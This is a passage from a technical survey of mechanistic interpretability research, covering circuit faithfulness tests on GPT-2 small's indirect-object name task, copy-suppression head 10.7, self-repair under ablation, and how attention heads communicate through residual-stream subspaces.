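where $m$ is an average measure such as the logit difference, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component replaced. Subtracting $m(\emptyset)$ removes the credit a circuit would otherwise get for information in the replacements themselves. The same paper tests completeness by removing the whole circuit and checking that performance falls to the level of $\emptyset$. That is a much easier test than the original one, because it tries only a single set $K$, the entire circuit.

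Normalisation does not determine which replacement activations to use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get with activations from another prompt, but that average activations led to much more complete circuits. Even those circuits were not fully faithful by the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. Circuit size is also an arbitrary choice, so the MIB benchmark scores circuits over a range of sizes.

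A circuit can also pass all these tests without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and whole MLP layers for six tasks, including the name task, from five models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Mostly the same components recurred from prompt to prompt. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second discovery method. The circuits overlapped largely because they shared MLP layers, which made up over 90% of the components in the two Gemma models under the first method. The result casts more doubt on automatically extracted circuits than on the 26 heads, because Wang and colleagues selected only heads and left every MLP layer running.

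### Whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes

If a circuit explains what a model does, it should make the same errors as the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 prompts for the name task and found 884 on which GPT-2 small wrongly gave the repeated name the higher logit. They tested the 26-head circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right. For each prompt they checked only whether the circuit preferred the same name as the model, so a circuit that always chose the right name would match the model on all of the successes and none of the errors.

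| Replacement for omitted heads | Normalised faithfulness | Successes reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over three-name prompts | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Output on one three-name prompt | 0.64 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants learned to match the full model | 0.91 | about 100% | 10.0% |

The learned constants come from optimal ablation, a method proposed in 2024. For each head outside the circuit, it finds the fixed output that brings the circuit's predictions closest to the full model's. This makes the replacement less arbitrary, but here the circuit reproduced the fewest of the full model's errors with it. The circuit reproduced the most with the other replacement that lowered the faithfulness score, partly because that replacement made the circuit wrong more often overall.

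In many errors the two names nearly tie, so any small disturbance could reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired 805 of the errors with successes that had almost the same margin between the names. With averages as replacements, the circuit reproduced 94.9% of these successes and 14.8% of the errors. Sensitivity to small changes would have affected both groups similarly, so the circuit has a bias towards the right answer that the model lacks. Three automated methods that try to match the model's full output reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors under the same replacement.

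To find the missing components, the researchers then used gradients to rank 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular token position. They kept those that helped the circuit reproduce more errors without losing many successes. The final circuit had 63 additions to the original 26 heads. On 26,000 new prompts, it reproduced 169 of 225 errors (75.1%), up from 32 (14.2%). Agreement on successes fell from 99.3% to 98.9%, a loss of 106 prompts compared with 137 additional errors reproduced. On a separate set of 5,200 new prompts, agreement on successes fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half-point limit set for the search.

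Enlarging the circuit at random or biasing it towards the repeated name reproduces fewer of the errors. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41%, and adding a constant to the repeated name's logit reproduced 20%. The non-random additions make the circuit more than three times as large, and it still misses a quarter of the errors.

Most of the recovered errors arise through heads that were already in the circuit. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Courtney". In the enlarged circuit, information about the object, "bone", changes what the S-inhibition heads collect from the second "Courtney". Their output then makes the name movers attend more to the wrong name. Patching this altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors. In a second experiment, the researchers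 replaced the information the added heads read from the object with that for "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed.

A second route runs through the keys. Five first-layer heads and later MLP layers change the vector at the correct name, so some name movers attend to that name less and negative name movers attend to it more. Patching only the name movers' keys at that position reproduced 35 of the errors. Wang and colleagues had set these keys aside because the correct name comes before any repetition. The keys therefore cannot carry information about repetition, but they can carry other properties of the name.

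These results leave the explanation of how the model usually gets the right answer largely intact, since the additions mostly change the inputs of heads already identified. But they also show that the explanation omits what the model does with the rest of the sentence. The original test was unlikely to reveal this because it averaged over prompts with different object words, which removed most of those words' influence. Zhang and colleagues traced these routes only in GPT-2 small, and only for the errors their search found.

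Other evidence suggests that the objects in the templates are not interchangeable. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts with eight possible objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned "the keys", but on 19 of the other 255. Over five random sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so a model that continued with "the" would fail even if it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The figures therefore can't be compared with the 99.3% success rate in the original study, and they don't show that the circuit produces the wrong name after "the keys".

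### The order in which copying and suppression develop

All these tests examine a finished model. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the name task through the training of three Pythia models. Early in training, all three preferred the repeated name for a period. The 160-million-parameter model did worst after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, when the right name had the higher logit in only 32% of prompts. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period. Neither name was yet a likely continuation, with average probabilities of 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the right one.

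This low point also appeared in nine other runs of the 160M model with different random seeds, data orders or initial weights. It persisted with new names and templates, and in 34 handwritten sentences with varied syntax.

To locate the harmful information, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 3 to 5, with the one from a prompt that had an unrelated name at that position. At the low point, this raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200. In the finished model, it lowered the difference from +3.790 to −0.333. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effect, so the change comes from disrupting the original contents rather than from introducing another name. Random replacements at other positions also had large effects, but the effect changed sign only at the second mention.

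| Position replaced with random vectors | Change at the low point | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| Token after it | −0.82 | −4.45 |
| Second mention | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| Right name | −3.54 | −9.06 |

The fully trained 160M model thus depends on the second mention, as GPT-2 small does. But the experiment replaces everything stored at that position, so it cannot separate the effect of the repetition from the effect of the name itself.

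The next experiment tested whether particular heads cause the early preference by copying. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose replacement shifted the prediction toward the correct name, 21 of the 144 in the 160M model, and fixed this selection before the main test. They then replaced each selected head's output at the last position with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. These prompts used many names in both orders, so the average did not promote one particular competing name. The test prompts shared no names or templates with the prompts used to compute the average. The logit difference improved in all three models.

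This shows that the heads favour the wrong name, but not that they copy it. To test for copying, the researchers replaced the value vectors at the first mention with another name's, in these heads only, and left the second mention unchanged. In the 160M model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3, so the heads were copying the name they read, as name movers do.

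At this stage the models do not yet suppress the repeated name. In each finished model, the researchers identified the head whose removal most reduced the preference for the right name, and traced it back through training. In the finished 160M model, this head directly lowers the repeated name's logit, and its attention from the last position falls 93% on the name's second mention. At the low point, that share was under 1% and the head had almost no direct effect. A thousand steps later, the share had reached 85%.

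For each model, the researchers then copied one head's mature query, key, value and output weights into the model at its low point and left everything else unchanged.

| Pythia model | Gain from replacing the copying heads | Logit difference at the low point | With the mature suppressing head | Share of later improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | +0.80 | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% |
| 410M | +0.29 | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% |
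| 1B | +0.38 | −0.54 | +0.98 | 41% |

The early models therefore already supply enough of the information the suppressing head needs, and a large part of what is missing is the head's own weights. Those weights leave between a third and two thirds of the improvement unexplained. The finished model also does not rely on this head alone. Without it, the 160M model still preferred the right name in 78% of prompts, and the 1B model in 99%.

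This supports the division of labour in the original account, in which some heads copy names and others stop the model from predicting the repeated one. How the repeated name is suppressed may differ between models, however. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention, but they suppress the name by changing where the name movers attend. In the Pythia measurements, a head lowers the repeated name's logit through its own output. A head's role can also change during training. In the released 160M model, the heads whose copying was harmful at the low point later became useful as a group.

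The evidence beyond these three models is less detailed. In two GPT-2 models trained by researchers at Stanford, information about the repetition was harmful early in training and helpful later. The head that eventually suppressed the repeated name, which was different in each model, had almost no effect at the early stage. In OLMo-1B, which is from another model family, replacing the state at the second mention also changed from helping to hurting, although the early gain was only 0.04. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may be of little use until there is a copied name to suppress, or the order may follow from the training data. Testing these explanations would require changing the data or how copying develops, then measuring when suppression appears.

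## A head that suppresses copying

On the name task, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the right answer, which seems an odd thing for training to reward. *Copy Suppression* explains this with a rule that also covers most of what the head does on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. The rule applies to "Mary" because the name movers have just copied it. (The paper's labels for heads 10.7 and 11.10 are L10H7 and L11H10.)

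### From a copied prediction to a lower logit

One of the paper's prompts is "All's fair in love and". Components before layer 10 predict "love" again, since most words become more likely once they have appeared. At "and", head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

Researchers can see the early prediction with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. As an invented example, suppose only these two tokens have nonzero probability, the head puts 0.6 of its attention on "love", and full attention would subtract 4 from that token's logit.

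| | Logit of "love" | Logit of "war" | Probability of "love" | Probability of "war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before head 10.7 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 73% | 27% |
| After head 10.7 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 20% | 80% |

The head writes nothing about "war". It would lower "love" by just as much if "love" were the right answer.

For the head to find "love", its query at "and" must represent a token that isn't at that position. Earlier copying supplies this information. A head that directly raises the logit of a token $T$ must write a vector that points partly along that token's unembedding vector, $u_T$. By layer 10, the stream at "and" is therefore some multiple $c$ of $u_{\text{love}}$ plus a remainder $r$. If $e_{\text{love}}$ is the vector that identifies "love" where it occurs in the text, head 10.7 gives that position the score

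$$(c\,u_{\text{love}} + r)^{T} W_{QK}\, e_{\text{love}} = c\,u_{\text{love}}^{T} W_{QK}\, e_{\text{love}} + r^{T} W_{QK}\, e_{\text{love}}$$

up to a constant factor. If $u_T^{T} W_{QK}\, e_T$ is large for every token $T$, the head attends to whichever token the model is about to repeat, and attends more when the prediction is stronger. This is Q-composition. What the copying heads write to change the logits also changes the query of a later head.

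### Evidence from the weights

To test this, the researchers needed a vector $e_T$ for each token. They used the first MLP layer's output for the token alone, because in GPT-2 small this output largely replaces the embedding. Deleting the embedding from the residual stream just after that layer lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

The head's QK circuit seems to respond to a predicted token more than to the token at the current position. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a query made from a token's unembedding vector gave its highest score to that same token. Tokens matched themselves much less well when the queries were made from $e_T$ instead. This drop suggests that the head isn't simply matching similar vectors, which could happen because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

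The OV circuit does the suppressing. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token's own logit is among the ten that fall most, out of about 50,000. On web text, the same was true in 78% of cases where the head put more than a tenth of its attention on a token. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the", whose appearance is weak evidence of whether they will come next.

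The head also suppresses variants of the word it attends to. In 42% of the cases from web text, the attended token ranked among the ten most suppressed tokens but not first. In those cases, the most suppressed token was usually a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

The QK account is less accurate on real text than these tables suggest. When the researchers recomputed the attention paid to each token using only the part of the stream along that token's unembedding vector, they recovered only 25% of the head's effect. Allowing for related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61%. On the name task, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the unembedding vector of "Mary" affected 10.7's attention slightly more than the parallel part did. The researchers do not know what the perpendicular part represents.

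### How much of the head the rule covers

The paper's main test removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each point in a text, it keeps the head's contributions from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranks as most strongly predicted, and replaces the others with averages. It then keeps only the part of each remaining contribution that lies along the attended token's own unembedding vector, and only if that part lowers the token's logit.

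They compared this with replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The KL divergence $D$ measures how far the resulting next-token probabilities are from the intact model's, and is zero if they are identical. The share of the effect preserved is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head averaged}}}$$

with both divergences averaged over web text. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, it was 88.1%.

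By another measure, the filtered head preserved 82% of the average change in loss, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. The share was only 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss at each token. The filters are also fairly permissive, because they preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though never as much as for 10.7. The filters keep the head's actual attention weights on the remaining tokens, so the 76.9% figure doesn't depend on explaining how strongly the head attends to them.

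Copy suppression still describes the head's most useful work well. The researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head helps most, which account for half of its benefit. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

### Why suppression can lower the loss

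Copying often makes a model too confident. Suppose that earlier heads give a repeated token a probability of 90%, but it turns out to be right only 70% of the time, and that there is one alternative. The average loss is

$$-0.7 \ln 0.9 - 0.3 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.76$$

Lowering the repeated token's logit by 1.35 reduces its probability to 70% and the average loss to 0.61. The loss rises in the 70% of cases where the token is right, but falls by more in the other 30%. A suppressing head can therefore hurt most of the predictions it changes and still be useful. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, but it helps on average.

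The researchers also measured calibration, the match between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right. Most heads made GPT-2 small more overconfident, while head 10.7 and the other negative heads made it less so. This doesn't establish why such heads form, since they may form to correct copying in earlier layers, with better calibration as a by-product. Another possible reason is that a model with one matrix for embedding and unembedding tends to predict the current token again, and needs something to counteract this. That cannot be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

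### Less copying leaves less to suppress

Copy suppression explains why heads 10.7 and 11.10 take part in self-repair on the name task. Without the name movers' prediction of "Mary", these two heads have less to suppress. In one test, the researchers left the name movers in place but replaced what the two heads received from them with activations from a prompt with three unrelated names. The difference in each head's attention to the two names fell almost to zero (0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10).

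The researchers then removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Most of the rest came from the backup heads.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. That is about half of what those heads had gained, presumably because other components adjusted in turn.

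### How this distorts single-head ablations

Suppressing heads also compensate for each other. Suppose a copying head adds 4 to a token's logit, then head 10.7 halves the logit and head 11.10 halves it again. These numbers are invented and exaggerate the effect.

| Removed | Copying head | 10.7 | 11.10 | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Copying head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
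| 10.7 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 11.10 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10.7 and 11.10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing the copying head changes the logit by 1, although its direct effect is 4. Removing either suppressing head alone also changes the logit by 1, although 10.7 writes twice as much as 11.10. Removing both suppressing heads changes it by 3, more than the two separate changes combined. Single-head ablation therefore underestimates the effects of the copying head and 10.7, the earlier suppressing head.

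An experiment on web text supports this relation between the two heads. The researchers kept the direct effect of head 10.7 on the logits but stopped its output from reaching later components. Head 11.10 then received no signal that the token's logit had already fallen, so it should have lowered the logit again. The model's loss rose, but it rose only about half as much when the researchers left the connection from 10.7 to 11.10 intact. The KL divergence was nearly the same in both versions, which they had not expected.

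The replacement value can distort an ablation further. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement $v$ for a component's activation on the same scale they used for the name movers, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the opposite signal:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the component's activations on two contrasting prompts, and $\Delta$ is the second activation minus the first. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 5 on a false one. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = 2(4-0)/2 = 4$ for the true statement, which makes the neuron's signal four times as strong instead of removing it. A later component that opposes the neuron will then oppose it more, and the result will look like damage rather than repair.

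Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation and either holding the normalisation fixed or using path patching. They worry more about measuring exact contributions than about finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Even a large underestimate may not change which ones a researcher selects. Researchers could still miss borderline components and those whose loss is almost fully repaired.

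### Other causes of self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. When a middle attention layer was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit and did so less when that logit was smaller. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers.

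The MLP layers thus produce the same kind of self-repair as copy suppression. The paper calls it erasure and distinguishes it from a backup that takes over. If a component writes $x$ and a later one writes $-x$ in response, removing the first changes nothing because the later one was already cancelling it. If a backup instead writes $x$ only when the original is missing, removing the original also changes nothing, even though the output depended on it. Ablation gives the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring the later components in the intact model. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for either effect.

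In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda traced some of the erasure to individual neurons. When they removed head 30.8 on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of that effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differed between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. The researchers also had the informal impression that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired.

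Ahmad and colleagues found the same standing opposition in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the models judged statements true or false, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, whose outputs favour or disfavour words such as "true" and "wrong". Of these, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal in proportion to its strength, and 16 reinforced it. Because the researchers chose components by the words they affect, these proportions may not hold for the models' other components.

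Estimates of the role of layer normalisation vary with the intervention. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated 30% for heads removed on ordinary text. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed on the name task, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, but they replaced a signal with its opposite instead of removing it, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

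### Two kinds of inhibition

The S-inhibition heads and head 10.7 both rely on Q-composition, but on opposite sides of the copying.

| | Attention inhibition | Output suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the name task | S-inhibition heads | 10.7 and 11.10 |
| Position in the chain | Before the copying head | After the copying head |
| Source of the Q-composition | The inhibiting head changes the copying head's query | The copying head changes the suppressing head's query |
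| What responds | The copying head's attention | The token's logit |

Suppose a copying head adds 6 to a token's logit when it attends only to that token. If it divides its attention equally between "Mary" and "John", each name gains 3. If inhibition cuts the share of "John" to 12%, "John" gains 0.7 and "Mary" gains 5.3, so "Mary" leads by 4.6. If output suppression instead lowers "John" by the same 2.3, "Mary" stays at 3 and leads by 2.3. Attention inhibition has twice the effect here because the attention taken from "John" moves to "Mary".

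Attention inhibition can at most cancel what the copying head would have written, whereas output suppression can lower a logit whatever raised it, including an MLP layer, and can push it below its original value. Output suppression has a negative direct effect on the logits. Attention inhibition may have almost no direct effect, so researchers trace it by path patching into the copying head.

### Copy suppression in other models

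Heads also suppress copying outside the name task. On repeated random tokens, some heads lower the logit that an induction head would raise. *Copy Suppression* found that, across several GPT-2 and Pythia models, heads that did this strongly also tended to suppress the copied name in the name task. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest on both tasks.

The researchers repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most reduced the model's preference for the right answer in the name task. Pythia models showed weaker signs of copy suppression in the behavioural tests. The researchers did not work out the mechanism in these models, as they had for head 10.7.

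Output suppression is a broader category than copy suppression. The suppressing heads that Dahiya and Blondin traced in Pythia attend to the wrong answer, whereas head 10.7 attends mostly to the right one. The Pythia heads may therefore respond to the repetition rather than to an earlier component's prediction.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines cases where adding a negation makes Gemma 3 12B change its answer. The researchers restored the outputs that five selected heads had produced without the negation. This shifted the model's preference back towards the original answer by 21% on a normalised scale, compared with 2% for random sets of heads. Restoring only what head 31.13 collected from answer tokens raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 nats. These heads help suppress the original answer, but the experiment doesn't show that an earlier prediction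 of that answer triggers them.

Whole layers can also oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down, the opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. Most of this opposition comes from MLP layers, while the outputs of different attention layers tend to point in similar directions. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, where copy suppression is clearest, so the two are probably separate mechanisms.

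## How one head's output reaches another head

When name mover head 9.9 of GPT-2 small computes its query, 108 heads and nine MLP layers have already added their outputs to the same 768 numbers in the residual stream. Four of those heads are the S-inhibition heads, whose output largely determines which name head 9.9 copies. The residual stream has no labels showing which head wrote what. A later head can pick out one contribution only by its direction, because its query matrix responds to some directions and ignores others. Elhage and colleagues use the term "communication channel" for a set of directions that one head writes to and another reads from.

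Path patching can show that a signal passes between two heads, but not which directions carry it. The composition score may not help find them, even though it compares what one head writes with what another reads. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had already connected did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

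### Splitting a head into parts

A head in GPT-2 small can pass on only 64 numbers, so singular value decomposition splits its OV matrix into 64 parts:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^{T}$$

Each part reads the stream along one direction, $v_k$, and writes along another, $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. The 64 reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the 64 writing directions. If $c_k$ is the composition score of part $k$ with a later head, the score $c$ of the whole matrix follows:

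$$c^2 = \frac{\sum_k s_k^2\, c_k^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

The whole-matrix score is therefore an average that gives strong parts the most weight, and a perfect match in one weak part hardly changes it. Take an invented stream with two dimensions. The earlier head writes mostly along the first, and the later head reads only the second:

$$W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

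| | Strength | Score with the later head |
|---|---|---|
| First part | 5 | 0 |
| Second part | 1 | 1 |
| Whole matrix | | 0.20 |

A later head that read a random direction would score 0.66 on average, so the whole-matrix score makes this connection look weaker than chance, even though the second part matches exactly.

Merullo and colleagues found the same pattern in the S-inhibition heads. They number the parts from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of head 8.6. Its score with name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. Each of the other S-inhibition heads had a dominant part. The duplicate-token head 3.0 reached the S-inhibition heads through two parts.

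### The inhibition channel

The researchers checked whether the model uses these parts by setting one strength $s_k$ to zero, rebuilding the head's weights and running the name task again. They measured the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the best-matching part of a single head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, though the effect was small for head 7.3.

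A second test kept only one part of each S-inhibition head. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when the test kept the best-matching parts, and to 0.04 when it kept the strongest parts. The parts that write the most therefore don't carry the inhibition signal.

The researchers then replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that part 8.10.1 writes. Depending on the sign and size of the multiple, the name mover avoided either the first name or the second, regardless of which one the sentence repeated. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained nothing from the prompt. A single direction can therefore carry the position signal that Wang and colleagues identified.

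*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had warned that steering of this kind can mislead, because patching along a direction may change the output through a route the model does not normally use. In reply, Merullo and colleagues patched the channel between closely matched prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and made the model prefer the other name in 35% of cases. In the earlier paper, the corresponding figures for a direction fitted to the task with gradients were 111.5% and 45.1%. A large effect does not by itself rule out an unusual route, but the weight edits are harder to dismiss because they only remove something the head already writes.

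In Pythia-160M, the researchers found one inhibition head, which also reached a mover head mainly through a single part. But a high score does not show what a connection is for. Of the heads the researchers checked against name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, head 8.3 has the strongest matching part, yet removing that part barely affects the name task. Head 8.3 attends from a verb to a plausible object, such as from "eating" to "pork" but not from "drinking" to "pork". Steering along its channel slightly raised the name mover's attention to such words on average, but the results were inconsistent between examples.

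### Recalling an item from a list

On ordinary text, the S-inhibition heads are active mainly in lists, where they attend from a comma to earlier items. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested them on a shopping task. Each prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats them in a shuffled order of purchase but leaves out the last one, as in "I need a cup, a pen and a ball. First I'll get the ball, then the cup, then the". Because the order is shuffled, an induction head alone cannot find the answer. GPT-2 small does worse as the lists get longer, and tends to predict the last object in the first list.

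Moving one head's output along its channel made the name mover attend to the first or last object, but not reliably to the objects in between. The researchers then varied three parts together, trying every combination of 21 values for each. Each position in the list had its own region in the resulting three-dimensional space. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

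For each prompt, the researchers next set the three parts to values from the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's level with four. Because the intervention supplies the position of the right answer, it shows that the name mover can follow a better signal but leaves open whether the model could compute one. The fragmented regions may explain some of the model's trouble with long lists, though the heads that work out which object is missing may fail too. Larger Pythia and OPT models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also did worse on longer lists, but the researchers did not look for the channel in them.

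### Why singular vectors might match features

Singular value decomposition is one of infinitely many ways to split a matrix into rank-one parts. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examined when the singular vectors should align with the features a model uses. In their toy model, each token is a sum of features, and a head must attend when one feature is present at the query and another at the key. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value aligned with the two features.

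They also prove a version of this result. If the head should respond only to query feature $x$ and key feature $y$, the trained matrix has a single part, with directions

$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how all the features at the query and key are spread through the space. If they are spread evenly, both matrices are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors match the features exactly. If the spread is uneven, the directions tilt.

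Alignment still appeared with 20 feature pairs, but the researchers had given every pair a different strength. Two parts of equal strength can be rotated into each other without changing the matrix, so the decomposition cannot separate them. Another limitation is that the theory concerns QK matrices, while Merullo and colleagues mostly split OV matrices. The theory makes their method more plausible but does not guarantee that any particular part is a meaningful unit.

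### A wider channel for induction

Merullo and colleagues found no dominant part in the connection from a previous-token head to an induction head, likely because that connection must carry a lot of information. One dimension is enough to signal "avoid the first name", but the input to an induction head must identify which of some 50,000 tokens came before.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, looked for a wider channel. They first trained a two-layer model, with one head per layer, to copy repeated sequences. At around step 2,000, it suddenly began to copy sequences unlike those in training. At the same time, the main directions the first head wrote to became aligned with those the second head read from.

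They then tested whether heads in pretrained models share such a channel. When they exchanged QK matrices among the strongest induction heads, the probability of correct copying changed only mildly. It fell much further when they substituted matrices from random other heads. The induction heads are therefore roughly interchangeable in what they read, which would be surprising if each had a private connection to one previous-token head.

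To locate the shared directions, Song and colleagues stacked the QK matrices of the top induction heads and took the strongest reading directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. They edited a quarter of the model's heads in one of two ways:

$$W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK} V V^{T} \qquad \text{or} \qquad W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}\left(I - V V^{T}\right)$$

The first edit lets these heads compute attention only from the shared directions, and the second lets them use only the remaining directions. In GPT-2, $V$ had 50 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Copying accuracy fell slightly with the first edit and heavily with the second. The first result is more informative, because removing what induction heads read most strongly would damage copying under almost any explanation of how they work. Song and colleagues call the shared directions a bridge subspace, and report similar results in larger models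 using a subspace with a twentieth of the stream's dimensions.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a score that suits wide channels. It ignores how strongly a head uses each direction and measures only how far two subspaces overlap. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases for what one head writes and another reads, then

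$$\text{PK} = \lVert U^{T} U' \rVert_F^2$$

The kernel equals the number of shared dimensions when the shared directions match exactly and the rest are at right angles. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream, it averages about 5.3 out of 64. In a two-layer model, the kernel was high only when either of two previous-token heads was paired with the top induction head, and only one of these pairs stood out clearly on the composition score.

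In GPT-2 small, the two methods for reading connections from weights find different parts of the name circuit.

| Connection | Splitting into parts | Projection kernel, 20 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers, through queries | One part per head stands out | Includes 8.10 to 9.6 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads, through keys | No part stands out | Includes connections from 4.11 and 5.6 |
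| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads, through values | Two parts stand out | None |

The kernel probably misses the last connection because a narrow channel adds little to the total overlap. One perfectly shared dimension adds at most 1 to a score that averages 5.3 by chance. Head 8.10 stands out by both methods, which suggests it shares more than just the steering direction with the name movers.

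### One behaviour across several heads

Because heads write to a shared channel, it is less important which head wrote a message. A single computation within a layer may also involve several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces that can span every head in a layer. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few on any token. Removing any combination of the others, even the one chosen to do the most damage, should leave the output nearly unchanged.

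For a query piece $c$ and a key piece $c'$, let $v$ be the direction each reads from the stream and $u^h$ the vector it produces in head $h$. The head's attention score, up to a constant factor, is then a sum over pairs:

$$\sum_{c,c'} \left(v_c^{T} x_i\right)\left(u_c^{h\,T} R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}^{h}\right)\left(v_{c'}^{T} x_j\right)$$

Here $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation that encodes the distance between the two positions. Because of this rotation, Merullo and colleagues did not compute query and key scores for models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama. Keeping the rotation in the sum shows how a pair's effect changes with distance.

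In the second layer of this model, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and would normally be called a "previous-token head". Several other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this attention to one query piece and one key piece, each active on over 96% of tokens. Together, the two pieces raise attention scores for nearby tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

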